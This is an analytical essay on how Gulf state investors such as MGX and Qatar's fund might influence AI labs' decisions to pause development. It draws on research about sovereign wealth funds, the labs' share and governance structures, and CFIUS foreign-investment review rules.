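Qatar now has an AI strategy too. On 23 November 2026 Washington approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to the country, according to The Wall Street Journal. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. That is more than eight times as many chips as Washington approved for either Saudi Arabia or the UAE in 2025. Qatar's investment authority first put money into Anthropic more than a year before the approval, so the investment seems unlikely to have been payment for the chips.

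Qatar has only just got permission to import American chips, so it would lose more than its neighbours if Washington froze chip exports as part of a pause. If a single lab stopped training, Qatar would lose little apart from some of the value of its shares.

### What a pause would cost

How much a pause would set a government back depends on who pauses as well as on what the government wants. The table separates models from chips because a pause could delay one without affecting the other.

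| Goal | One lab pauses | All US labs pause | Every country pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial return | Small loss, since rivals may gain | Larger loss across the portfolio | Large loss, but Chinese labs take no customers |
| Early access to models | Small loss, since other labs still sell theirs | Largest loss if Chinese labs move ahead | Delay, with no loss of position |
| Chips | Almost none | Depends on American export policy | Likely loss, because inspectors would want limits on big data centres |
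| Influence with Washington | None, unless Washington blames the investor | Depends on whether Washington wants the pause | Some loss, because labs need less Gulf money |

MGX's stakes in rival labs reduce its losses when only one of them pauses. Suppose, with invented figures, that it owns $25 billion of Anthropic shares and $15 billion of OpenAI and SpaceX shares. If Anthropic pauses alone, its shares fall 10% and the others rise 5% as customers switch. MGX then loses $2.5 billion and gains $0.75 billion, a net loss of $1.75 billion. If all three pause and every share falls 10%, it loses $4 billion. Neither loss belongs in S, but a government that wanted only returns would still have more reason to oppose an industry-wide pause than a pause by one firm.

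Early access is a benefit, though Abu Dhabi doesn't depend on one supplier for it. OpenAI signed four agreements with government bodies and leading companies there on 2 November, and the crown prince attended. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems for staff to use Claude, but the records don't show how much they use it or for what. Ownership is also a weak guarantee of access. After the June shutdown of Mythos and Fable, the first institutions to get Mythos 5 back were American.

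A pause by all the American labs would be much worse for access if China's labs carried on. G42 needs American approval for its chips, and American officials have pressed it to cut its Chinese ties. A customer without that constraint could buy the better Chinese model, but Abu Dhabi would risk its chip supply by doing so. S is probably largest for the UAE in this case. If every country stopped, the UAE would get new models later but would not fall behind anyone, and it might have time to catch up.

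A pause that applied only in the United States would leave a loophole wherever American chips had been exported, such as at a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington could close it by inspecting the campus, limiting what runs there or stopping further exports. The Gulf governments might accept inspections, since they already have to reassure Washington about China. An export freeze would hurt all three countries, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar would be at an earlier stage of building.

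A Gulf investor seeking influence with Washington would gain by supporting a slowdown the administration wanted, but would have reason to oppose one the administration thought would help China, or at least to keep quiet. In both cases the investor would be passing on Washington's preference, so calling it a Gulf goal would be misleading. A long pause would also reduce the labs' need for new money, which would weaken one of the UAE's bargaining assets.

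So S is probably small when a single lab pauses, which is the decision the earlier rule describes. In the earlier example, S was 30 and an influence weight of 0.067 was enough to stop the pause. If S were 5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the weight would have to reach 0.4, meaning the lab would have to care about a foreign government's goals almost half as much as its own revenue. S grows when all the American labs stop together, but a law or an industry agreement would usually be behind such a pause. Shareholders could not prevent it by influencing one lab, though they could still lobby against the law.

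OpenAI is the most likely exception. Abu Dhabi has more to lose from a pause at OpenAI than at other labs because of Stargate UAE, the company's planned data-centre campus in the emirate.

### Are they only hedging?

Perhaps these governments do not mind who builds the strongest model first. Buying shares in competing labs is a poor way to make one of them win, but it makes sense for an investor unsure which lab will. MGX invested this way, and Qatar's fund bought into both Anthropic and xAI. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio in the United States, according to Fitzgerald.

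"We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador in Washington said, as Combs reported in July. If he meant the choice between the United States and China, the export rule supports his claim, since the UAE has tied its chips, its defence and much of its money to the United States. But a country can commit itself to American AI and still have no preference among American labs, which fits the evidence better than either pure hedging or a plan to control the winner.

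It also changes what S measures. A government with no favourite among the labs loses little when one of them slows down, and may own part of the lab that benefits. But it still loses if the whole American industry slows down while China's does not. Hedging explains the share purchases well, but it is a weaker explanation for the years of lobbying for chips, or for why a national security adviser chairs the fund.

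The UAE's ambition to be an AI power in its own right is harder to measure. Reuters wrote in 2025 that the chip agreement could make the country "a third power center" in AI alongside the United States and China. A government with that aim would care who leads, because it would want to be among the leaders. But the UAE has no lab that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic, and its ambition depends on American chips. The April 2027 deadline will test how much it values independence. Selling G42 to American owners would suggest that Abu Dhabi wants computing power more than it wants to be a third power, and a refusal that put the chips at risk would suggest the opposite.

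## Do sovereign funds use their shareholdings for political ends?

A government can want chips or influence from an investment and still leave its fund alone to seek profit. Finance researchers have tested whether governments do this, using purchases that sovereign funds made from the 1980s onwards. They broadly agree that politics affects what the funds buy, but disagree about whether the funds then pressure the companies they invest in. None of their samples includes an AI lab.

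### What politicians do to a fund's choices

Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, compared funds that have politicians in their managing bodies with funds that don't. The 2,662 deals they studied, made by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007, were takeovers, stakes in private companies and negotiated purchases of shares in listed ones. Funds with politicians made 45% of their deals at home, compared with 31% for the rest. In a regression that gave larger deals more weight, funds with politicians involved were 41 percentage points more likely to buy at home, and funds that relied on outside managers were 27 percentage points less likely.

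The politicians' funds also seem to have bought at the wrong time. They chose industries whose shares were expensive relative to profits, and over the next year those valuations did about four percentage points worse than valuations in the industries other funds chose. Among the listed companies, about a fifth of the sample, their purchases returned 16% less over six months. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to political pressure to support weak local firms and a habit of buying whatever had already gone up.

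Bernstein and colleagues admit that they can't separate cause from effect. A government may put politicians in charge of a fund because the fund's job is to develop the home economy, in which case the politicians did not cause the fund to invest at home. The paper's measure of political involvement is also crude. It dates from 2008 and counts only two of the fifteen Middle Eastern funds as having politicians involved. When Bernstein and colleagues measured performance by operating profits instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

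MGX would surely count as a fund with politicians involved, since the UAE's national security adviser chairs its board. But the main distortion in the study is that such funds keep money at home, and MGX plans to invest mostly in the United States. Buying AI companies at record valuations does look like chasing a trend, but MGX has a $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic, where the study would lead one to expect a poor return.

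Political relations seem to affect which countries sovereign wealth funds invest in. In *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment*, Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) used a two-stage model to estimate whether a fund invests in a country and, if so, how much. They found that funds preferred countries with which their own governments had weaker political relations, contrary to what they had expected from research on ordinary foreign investment. Relations mattered less for the amount invested.

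A government might buy shares in a country to improve poor relations with it, which would be a political use of the money. It might also want good investments in places its allies' investors avoid. The country data fit both explanations. Abu Dhabi's case is different because the UAE was already close to Washington when MGX began buying into the labs, and wanted to get closer.

Sovereign funds may also prefer less visible investments where political relations are poor. IO&C's *SWFs invest differently in offshore private equity* describes a study by Sofia Johan, Knill and Mauck of 19 funds' investments in 424 companies between 1991 and 2010. Like other institutions, the funds generally preferred listed companies when they invested abroad. They were more willing to buy into private companies in countries with weak investor protection and weak political ties to the fund's home country. Private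 companies publish less, so outsiders are less likely to notice what a shareholder asks for.

The industries that sovereign funds choose are another clue. *Sovereign wealth funds targets selection* compares 344 listed firms that sovereign funds bought into between 1991 and 2011 with 663 that pension funds bought into. Sovereign funds were more likely than pension funds to invest in strategic industries, defined as finance, natural resources, mining, transport, telecommunications and utilities. One possible reason is that a government might want influence over a foreign telecoms company, but these industries also contain large, stable firms that suit an investor with a lot of money and no pensions to pay.

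### Active owners or passive ones?

Once a fund has bought shares, it can press the managers or leave them alone. Researchers often study this through share prices. They take the change in a company's share price around the announcement of a purchase and subtract the change they would expect from the wider market's movement. A large remaining gain suggests that other investors expect the new shareholder to help the company.

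Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, found that companies gained value when sovereign funds bought shares and lost value when they sold. The gains grew with the size of the stake up to a point and then shrank. Dewenter and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because a large shareholder can monitor managers and lobby for the company but can also take benefits for itself at the other owners' expense. They concluded that sovereign funds are often active investors, since slightly more than half of the companies later had at least one event that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing them.

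Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They too found that share prices rose when a fund bought in, but they found no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance. They argue that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors, which buy shares and rarely interfere. They studied 417 purchases, while Dewenter and colleagues studied 227 purchases and 45 sales.

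Both conclusions could be true. Dewenter and colleagues looked for signs of activity company by company, while Kotter and Lel looked for an average change. If a fund presses a few companies hard and ignores the rest, the average may hardly move. An event that suggests influence doesn't show what the fund wanted. For example, a fund that gets a bad manager replaced is acting like any other large shareholder.

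*Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an older working paper by Fernandes, takes the most favourable view. Fernandes found that after a fund bought a large stake, companies were better monitored, expanded abroad and could raise more capital. This could matter for a frontier lab, since a state investor may make a company easier to finance even if the investor never asks for anything.

### The sovereign discount

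Share prices tend to rise when almost any institution buys a stake, so we can learn little about sovereign funds from a gain alone. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) therefore compared 1,018 purchases of stakes in listed companies by 19 sovereign funds and their subsidiaries with 5,975 by private financial firms, all between 1980 and 2012. Over the three days around the announcement, share prices exceeded market-based predictions by 0.84% for sovereign purchases and 4.82% for private ones.

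Much of that gap exists because sovereign funds buy different companies, usually larger and more profitable ones. To isolate the effect of the buyer, the researchers took 558 sovereign purchases and matched each with three private ones. One match was random, one involved a similar company, and one involved a similar company on similar terms. The average gains were 0.50% for the sovereign funds and 4.03%, 1.10% and 1.81% for the matches in that order. The total gap then splits into three parts, in percentage points:

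$$\underbrace{(4.03-1.10)}_{\text{company}}+\underbrace{(1.10-1.81)}_{\text{terms}}+\underbrace{(1.81-0.50)}_{\text{buyer}}=2.93-0.71+1.31=3.53$$

A gap of 1.31 points remains after allowing for differences in the company and the deal. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the sovereign wealth fund discount and put it at more than $60 million per purchase on average. The matching can't rule out differences that the data don't record.

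A discount has two possible causes. Funds may impose their governments' political aims, or they may be so afraid of causing a political row that they don't supervise managers at all. Political funds should do worse at home, where their governments have more power over the company, while timid funds should do worse abroad, where people are most suspicious of them.

The results support the view that the funds have political aims. In the basic regression, the discount was 5.28 points for purchases at home and 0.54 points abroad. The discount also grew with the size of the stake when the fund's managers were not fully independent of their government. When a fund appointed a director, each further percentage point of ownership cut the price gain by about 0.1 points. Over the next three years, sales growth fell by 8.9 points at companies the funds had bought into and rose by 3.4 points at the matched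 companies.

The difference between domestic and foreign investments loses statistical significance in some versions of the regression. The link between larger stakes and larger discounts for politically controlled funds is more robust. Both results suggest that MGX's stake in Anthropic, which is foreign and probably between 1% and 5%, is among the holdings where political interference does least damage to the company's value, although damage to value is not quite the same as influence.

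Several of the funds in the sample now have links to the labs. The table gives the study's figures for these funds, with Norway's fund for comparison. The political score runs from 0 to 3. It is higher when the roles of government and managers are less clear and the managers have less say over particular investments.

| Fund | Purchases in sample | Average stake | Purchases with a board seat | Political score (2008) |
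|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | 66 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 3 |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | 16 | 33.8% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Temasek, Singapore | 196 | 19.1% | 5.9% | 1 |
| GIC, Singapore | 102 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 1 |
| Government Pension Fund Global, Norway | 402 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

If the scores still hold, a lab should worry less about Singapore's large stake in Anthropic than about a Qatari or Emirati stake of the same size. But the scores are old and were compiled before MGX and HUMAIN existed. Sovereign funds took board seats in 6.7% of their foreign purchases, against 29.5% for comparable private buyers.

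According to *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019), funds from autocracies can also shrink the discount by looking passive, for example by investing through a subsidiary. Similar signals from MGX, such as taking small stakes and appointing no director, might reassure a lab's staff and customers, but they would reveal less about what Abu Dhabi can ask for in private.

### Favours outside the boardroom

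Mubadala took no board seat in any of its 16 purchases, yet Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson use it as their main example of political influence. In 2009 it announced that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and wanted to become one of its ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two set up a finance company, Mubadala GE Capital, each contributing half the money. A press report described the venture as a cornerstone of Abu Dhabi's effort to build a financial industry and train its citizens to work in it. Moody's later called the venture's profitability "modest".

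Bortolotti and colleagues think General Electric agreed to the venture in return for Mubadala's capital, putting Abu Dhabi's development ahead of General Electric's other shareholders. They offer no document or witness to confirm the bargain. General Electric may have wanted a partner in the Gulf anyway, and Mubadala supplied half the venture's money.

Even so, the General Electric case is the closest precedent for Abu Dhabi's position in the labs. Mubadala co-founded MGX, and 0.6% of General Electric is a smaller share than MGX's minimum stake in Anthropic. If the researchers are right, Abu Dhabi got what it wanted through a separate business deal, without a shareholder vote or a director on the board. A lab could do a similar favour by opening an office or building data centres in the emirate. Such a deal would bring a government's goals into the lab's plans, but it wouldn't necessarily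 make the lab less willing to pause.

The Kuwait Investment Office held a majority of Grupo Torras, a Spanish conglomerate that collapsed. Accusers alleged that the office had taken $300 million from the group's reserves to win political support for the first Gulf War, mostly through public relations. The office controlled Torras, but no Gulf investor has comparable control over OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX.

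A shareholder might also influence politics through the company. In *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process*, Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017) found that sovereign funds tended to invest in American firms that already gave money to political campaigns, and that these firms gave more after the funds invested. The funds' preference for such firms grew stronger after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allowed companies to spend more freely on politics.

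American law bars foreign governments from contributing to campaigns, so a company they partly own could be a useful way to give indirectly. Calluzzo suggests that states wanting access to the US market have a clear reason to seek influence in American politics. The data, from 2005 to 2014, cover funds from eight countries, including Qatar and the UAE but also Norway and Canada, according to Newswise. Few people suspect Norway of buying influence in Washington. A firm might also give more because it is growing or expects new regulation, and a fund might invest for the same reasons.

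If the effect is real, it matters more for laws than for a single lab's decisions. A state investor that wanted to prevent a compulsory pause could encourage the lab to lobby against it, which the lab might have done anyway, without needing to persuade the lab's board.

### Why quiet pressure would not show up

These researchers rarely observed pressure directly. Bortolotti and colleagues write that they don't see companies' governance, so they infer it from share prices and accounts. Others infer motives from the countries or industries that funds choose. If a fund's chairman phoned a chief executive and the company changed its plans slightly, no one would record the call, and the share price might not move noticeably.

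Most of the studies also cover small holdings in listed companies. The median purchase in Bortolotti and colleagues' sample was 1.2% of the company. Bernstein and colleagues are the exception. They looked mainly at private deals, and the average stake was 57%, but they tested where funds invest and at what price, not how funds treat companies afterwards.

The small stakes in these studies are similar in size to the Gulf's holdings in the labs, but the money was mostly used differently. Only 13% of the sovereign purchases in Bortolotti and colleagues' sample gave the company new capital. In the rest, the fund bought shares from someone else, so the company received no money. Most Gulf money for the labs came through funding rounds, and the labs may want to raise more from the same investors. These studies are therefore little help in judging the influence investors have when a company may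 want more money from them.

The discount detects political aims only when they cost other shareholders money, so it tends to miss a government's pressure on a lab to keep training, which is usually profitable too. In the earlier example, state influence stopped a pause that would have cost the lab 8 commercially, so shareholders who cared only about money came out ahead. Their shares might have gone up, and a study of share prices would then have treated the state's influence as good for shareholders.

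Share prices would be a better test of the opposite case, in which a government wanted a lab to slow down and the other owners lost money as a result. A large discount would then be evidence that state money could support restraint.

### A voluntary code

Suspicion about funds' motives led to the Santiago Principles of 2008, a set of 24 good practices written by the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds. Countries with such funds formed the group with help from the International Monetary Fund. Under the principles, a fund should explain its legal form and who makes its decisions. It should invest on economic and financial grounds, and publicly state any other considerations that affect its choices. It should also publish its general approach to voting its shares in listed companies.

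The principles are voluntary. No court or regulator enforces them, and each fund largely judges its own compliance. They also leave much to interpretation. One asks that "relevant financial information" be made public, as Bernstein and colleagues note, but consistent figures on returns are hard to find for most funds. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, an older and larger fund than Mubadala, then reported its total returns only over 20 and 30 years.

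Qatar and the UAE belonged to the working group, and Saudi Arabia was an observer, but this is weak evidence of what their funds do today. Qatar's fund had the worst possible political score the year the principles appeared. Neither it nor MGX has disclosed what it paid for Anthropic shares, and both could argue that this is allowed because the principles don't require figures for individual deals.

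The code doesn't fit MGX well, because it was written with wholly state-owned funds in mind and MGX manages outside investors' money alongside Abu Dhabi's. Its most useful provision for MGX would be the duty to declare non-financial aims. If MGX stated publicly whether it weighs the UAE's chip supply when it invests in a lab, outsiders could hold it to that statement. But even a fund that complied in full would not have to disclose a private conversation with a lab's chief executive about a pause.

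## What votes, seats and information can a state investor get?

Formal control is power that comes from votes, board seats, vetoes or contractual rights. A shareholder's complaint carries more weight, for example, when the shareholder could also vote out the chief executive. Formal control is the easiest part of the influence weight, α, to estimate, because companies have to write most of it down. At all three labs, someone other than the outside investors chooses most of the directors or holds most of the votes. American rules on foreign investment also give a state fund a reason not to seek more formal control.

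### Anthropic's five classes of share

Shareholders rarely vote on decisions like a pause. Managers decide when to train or release a model, and directors can replace the managers, so a shareholder's main formal power is to elect directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its IPO, describes five classes of stock, three of which give their holders power but no share of the profits.

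| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners" | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

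The general votes include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' company casts its 50.1% through a single Class F share, and under the amended prospectus each founder has one vote on how the company casts that 50.1%. All the Class A shareholders, including the founders as individuals, divide the other 49.9%.

The trust has five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company, which would rule out an MGX executive.

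MGX does have some votes, because the IPO sold only Class A shares and MGX bought some of them. Suppose its whole stake were in Class A. A holding worth $20 billion, the least it can have, is about 206 million shares at the first day's closing price. The prospectus shows Dario Amodei keeping 237 million shares after the IPO, or 3.2% of Class A, so the class contains about 7.4 billion shares. MGX's part of the general votes would be

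$$\frac{206}{7{,}400}\times 49.9\% \approx 1.4\%$$

Each founder has 1.6% of the vote from personal shares, so with the Class F share the seven have about 61%. All other Class A shareholders combined have about 39%. In the earlier example with a small strategic loss, α had to reach 0.4 before a state's goals could stop a pause. A 1.4% vote that can't change any result adds nothing to α.

The founders could lose their majority if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row. That would begin a 450-day transition, after which the Class F and Class E shares would disappear without compensation, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. MGX's share of the general votes would then double to about 2.8%, though the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in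 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

Founders who can ignore MGX can also ignore a pension fund that wants them to slow down, so the structure protects their decisions whether they favor speed or restraint. Anthropic's legal form supports restraint a little more directly. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A shareholder who sued over a costly pause would probably have a weaker case than at an ordinary company.

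An investor in a private funding round can also negotiate a board seat, a non-voting observer seat, a veto over some decisions, or regular reports. Asianet Newsable's review of the prospectus mentions no such right for any state fund, but it is mainly about who stood to profit from the IPO, so the omission is weak evidence that no fund has one. GIC and MGX, which helped lead the Series G, could have asked for more than a typical investor.

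Information rights from private rounds usually end when a company lists its shares. Regulation FD, a US securities rule, now also limits what Anthropic can tell MGX privately. If a listed company gives important information to a shareholder who might trade on it, the company must generally publish it too, unless the shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. Advance warning of a pause would surely count as important.

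### OpenAI and SpaceX

Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the company that sells shares to investors, and it can remove any director. MGX's six or more purchases therefore gave it no say in who runs OpenAI, unless a contract granted it one.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. It came out of the restructuring with about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, so it would lose money if a pause cut the company's value. Even without a vote, MGX would therefore have some of its financial concerns shared in the boardroom.

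A private company does not have to publish its agreements with shareholders. MGX could have an observer at OpenAI's meetings, or a right to see results before their release, without the public knowing. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, so it was in a position to ask for either.

SpaceX now owns xAI, and Elon Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes because his shares carry more votes each than those of the public. In a hypothetical company where the founder owns 40% of the shares at ten votes each and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder casts 400 of every 460 votes, or 87%. An investor with 0.17% of the shares, the minimum estimate for HUMAIN, would cast less than 0.04%. HUMAIN calls itself a "significant" shareholder, but that doesn't mean it has a board seat or a veto. Any side agreements that HUMAIN, MGX or the Qatari and Omani funds made with xAI, and whether they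 survived the merger, are matters of private contract.

### When Washington reviews a foreign stake

A state fund that did win a seat or a veto would probably face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks and can recommend that the president block them.

CFIUS has always reviewed deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and control does not require owning most of the shares. The regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, "whether or not exercised", through votes, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or other means. These matters include closing or substantially altering research facilities, major spending, significant contracts, the handling of secret technical information,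 and the hiring and firing of senior managers. A right to forbid a lab to stop training is not on the list by name, but it would overlap with several of these, and the list also covers "similarly important matters".

The regulation's own examples show that rights count for more than percentages.

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Observer at board meetings | No control, but open to review if the firm is sensitive |
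| 7% | Can end the firm's significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven directors, plus standard protections | No control, but open to review if the firm is sensitive |
| 20% | Two standard protections, after a permanent promise to stay passive | No control |

The standard protections for a minority investor may include vetoes over a sale of all the company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy, or contracts with a majority owner. The investor may also have the right to buy new shares so that its percentage does not shrink. None of these rights would let a state fund stop a lab from pausing development.

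CFIUS also considers whether several shareholders belong to the same foreign state, so it could look at MGX, ATIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council together. Their combined stake in Anthropic would probably still be small.

Since February 2020 CFIUS has been able to review stakes that bring no control at all, if the American firm deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) explains. These "covered investments" have no minimum size. According to the text in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a stake qualifies if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

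- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about sensitive data, critical infrastructure, or the development or release of critical technologies.

Access to technical information or a board seat triggers review because it can be more useful to a government than the shares. Someone at a lab's board meetings might learn how the next model works and when it is due, and a government could pass that on to its own companies or security services. Financial results do not count as technical information, so a lab could share its revenue figures with a fund without triggering review.

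The last trigger is the most relevant to a decision to pause. If MGX had a contractual right to comment before a lab delayed a model, it would be involved in decisions about the release of a technology. It is less clear whether that technology is "critical", because the definition relies mainly on export-control lists, and the Commerce Department's June letter about Mythos and Fable applied to one company and soon lapsed. A lab might still count as sensitive because of its data, since millions of people share private information with chatbots.

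A Gulf fund can buy Class A shares on the stock market and vote them without coming under CFIUS review, as long as it stays short of control. CFIUS also does not treat a stake of 10% or less as a control deal if the investor holds it solely for passive investment. The investor's purpose and rights must both be passive, which is why the 7% and 9% investors in the examples fail the test.

### When a state-owned buyer must file

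Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but companies file because approval protects a deal from being reopened later. The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026) calls this protection a "safe harbour". eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file in two cases, normally at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

One case applies when a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive American firm and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in that investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 25% of the votes in the firm and 49% of the votes in the investor.

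The 49% is harder to calculate when the state owns the buyer through another company. Suppose a government owns 75% of a holding company, which owns 51% of the buyer. The holding company is then the buyer's parent, so the rule treats its 51% as 100%, and the government's interest is 75%. If the holding company owned only 49%, the government's interest would be

$$0.49\times 75\% = 36.75\%$$

and the parties would not have to file on this ground. For a fund with a general partner or similar manager, only the state's interest in the manager counts. MGX Fund I could therefore raise most of its money from outsiders and still count as state-owned, if one government held 49% of whatever entity manages it.

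No Gulf stake in a lab is close to the 25% threshold. If one counts general votes at Anthropic, a fund would need about half of all Class A shares to reach it, because the class has only 49.9% of those votes. Buying that many shares at the first day's closing price would cost about $360 billion, more than seven times the size of MGX Fund I.

The other case has no such threshold. It applies if the firm develops a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor, and the stake brings control or one of the rights that make a covered investment. A 1% stake with a board observer seat could be enough. But investors are exempt if the technology qualifies for certain exceptions to export licensing, including the Strategic Trade Authorization, which is meant for close partners. The UAE's move into a favoured export group in July might make Emirati investors eligible. MGX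 could then take a board seat at a lab without having to file, though CFIUS could still choose to review the investment.

CFIUS has a separate exemption for some investors from "excepted foreign states". That list first included Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and New Zealand joined in 2022. The UAE's new export status does not by itself put it on that list, because the two lists belong to different regulations.

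A Gulf fund can also invest through an American manager. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign investor to sit on the fund's advisory board without triggering review, provided that the American manager makes the decisions, the board has no power over them, and the investor gets no technical information or special rights. A venture fund with Gulf money in it could own shares in a lab on these terms, and the shares would appear under the venture fund's name. Gulf governments may therefore have a larger financial interest in the labs than their named investments, though these terms give them no say in how the venture fund votes.

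The rules also cover rights that an investor gains after buying its shares. If a lab gave an existing shareholder the right to appoint a director, CFIUS could review that change even if the shareholder bought nothing more. The rules apply to shares bought from a bankrupt seller too, so CFIUS could have reviewed ATIC's purchase of FTX's Anthropic shares if it had come with control, a board seat or access to technical information.

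CFIUS has already undone at least one Gulf investment close to the labs. *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) reports that in 2023 the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had to give up its stake in an AI chip start-up that Sam Altman also backed. The case doesn't show how CFIUS would treat a small holding in a company that trains models. CFIUS handles its cases in confidence, so it could have reviewed a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI without announcing it. It would have had no power to review those stakes if they came with only votes.

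### Faster approval for friendly investors

According to Martin, Gulf funds complain that CFIUS is too slow and its decisions are hard to understand. Yasir Al Rumayyan, who runs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, said in 2025 that the restrictions kept the fund from investing much more in the United States.

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 told the Treasury to create a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds, in advanced technology and other areas. The policy requires these investors to avoid partnering with America's adversaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Treasury began a pilot with several frequent filers in May 2025 and asked for public comments on a fuller version, the Known Investor Program, on 6 February 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known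 Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026).

Applicants would have to disclose their investment partners and business in adversary countries, foreign government subsidies, and where they get their hardware and software, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* adds that the Treasury asked whether sovereign wealth funds should have their own version of the questionnaire. MGX might have more to explain than most applicants because of G42's past work with Huawei.

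The programme was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told The National that he expected it to go live early in 2027. The programme won't change the formal timetable, but officials will already know the investor, so they can concentrate on the terms of each deal. The Treasury keeps the pilot's participants confidential, and MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority may already be among them.

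The faster review programme matters if a fund wants a board seat or access to a lab's research, but not if it wants a small voting stake, which doesn't need approval. A fund that asks for those rights today faces months of uncertainty, and a lab that would rather not grant them can point to the delay. A faster review would remove that excuse. But officials who no longer need to spend time on the buyer's identity could look harder at the rights it wants, so the programme might make it easier for Gulf funds to buy shares without making it much easier to get a board seat.

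### Shares that lose their votes

In 2007 and 2008, when sovereign funds were buying into American banks and technology companies, CFIUS could not yet review stakes that did not give the buyer control. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance*, by the law professors Gilson and Milhaupt, proposed that shares in an American company should lose their votes when a foreign government's fund buys them, and regain them when the fund sells to a non-state owner.

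Their argument assumes that ordinary shareholders all want the company's shares to be worth as much as possible. That agreement breaks down when one shareholder can gain in some other way. In their example, a shareholder who owns a tavern across the street from one of the company's factories opposes closing the factory, even though closing it may be good for the company. A government that wants technology or access to resources from a company is in the same position. Its outside interest is the strategic loss, S, in the rule for pausing.

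Gilson and Milhaupt doubted that disclosure would solve this, because a fund's motives remain hidden however much it publishes. Removing the vote avoids having to guess those motives, since it gives a fund seeking influence less for its money without taking anything of value from one that wants only a return. They admitted that nobody could point to a reported case of a sovereign fund misusing its influence in this way. They also expected other countries to retaliate by removing the votes from foreign shares held by American public funds such as Alaska's.

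Most sovereign funds might hardly notice losing their votes. Rose finds in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* that they are "almost entirely disengaged" from the governance of American companies, except for Norway's fund. If that is still true, the proposal would silence Norway's fund and take away a power that Gulf funds seldom use. Defenders could reply that a fund may be saving its vote for a decision its government cares about. Gilson and Milhaupt worried about this too, since a government's motives can change after it buys the shares.

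Anthropic's Class N shares work in a similar way. Holders share in the profits but don't vote, and a share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Gilson and Milhaupt's rule would apply by law to every foreign state, while Class N is a private arrangement used mainly for business partners such as Amazon, which has 1.92 billion Class N shares.

Class N shares could give a state more votes. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to MGX, they would normally become Class A shares, which MGX could vote. Under the 2008 proposal, a share would stay voteless as long as any government owned it. A lab that wanted to keep votes away from states would have to make conversion depend on who buys the shares.

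State funds may hold some Class N shares, since the prospectus describes the holders as only "primarily" business partners. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 14.7% of Anthropic, so the company has roughly 13.1 billion shares. Subtracting the 7.4 billion in Class A leaves about 5.7 billion in Class N. Alphabet owns about 1.8 billion shares. Even if they are all Class N, close to 2 billion Class N shares belong to holders other than Amazon and Alphabet.

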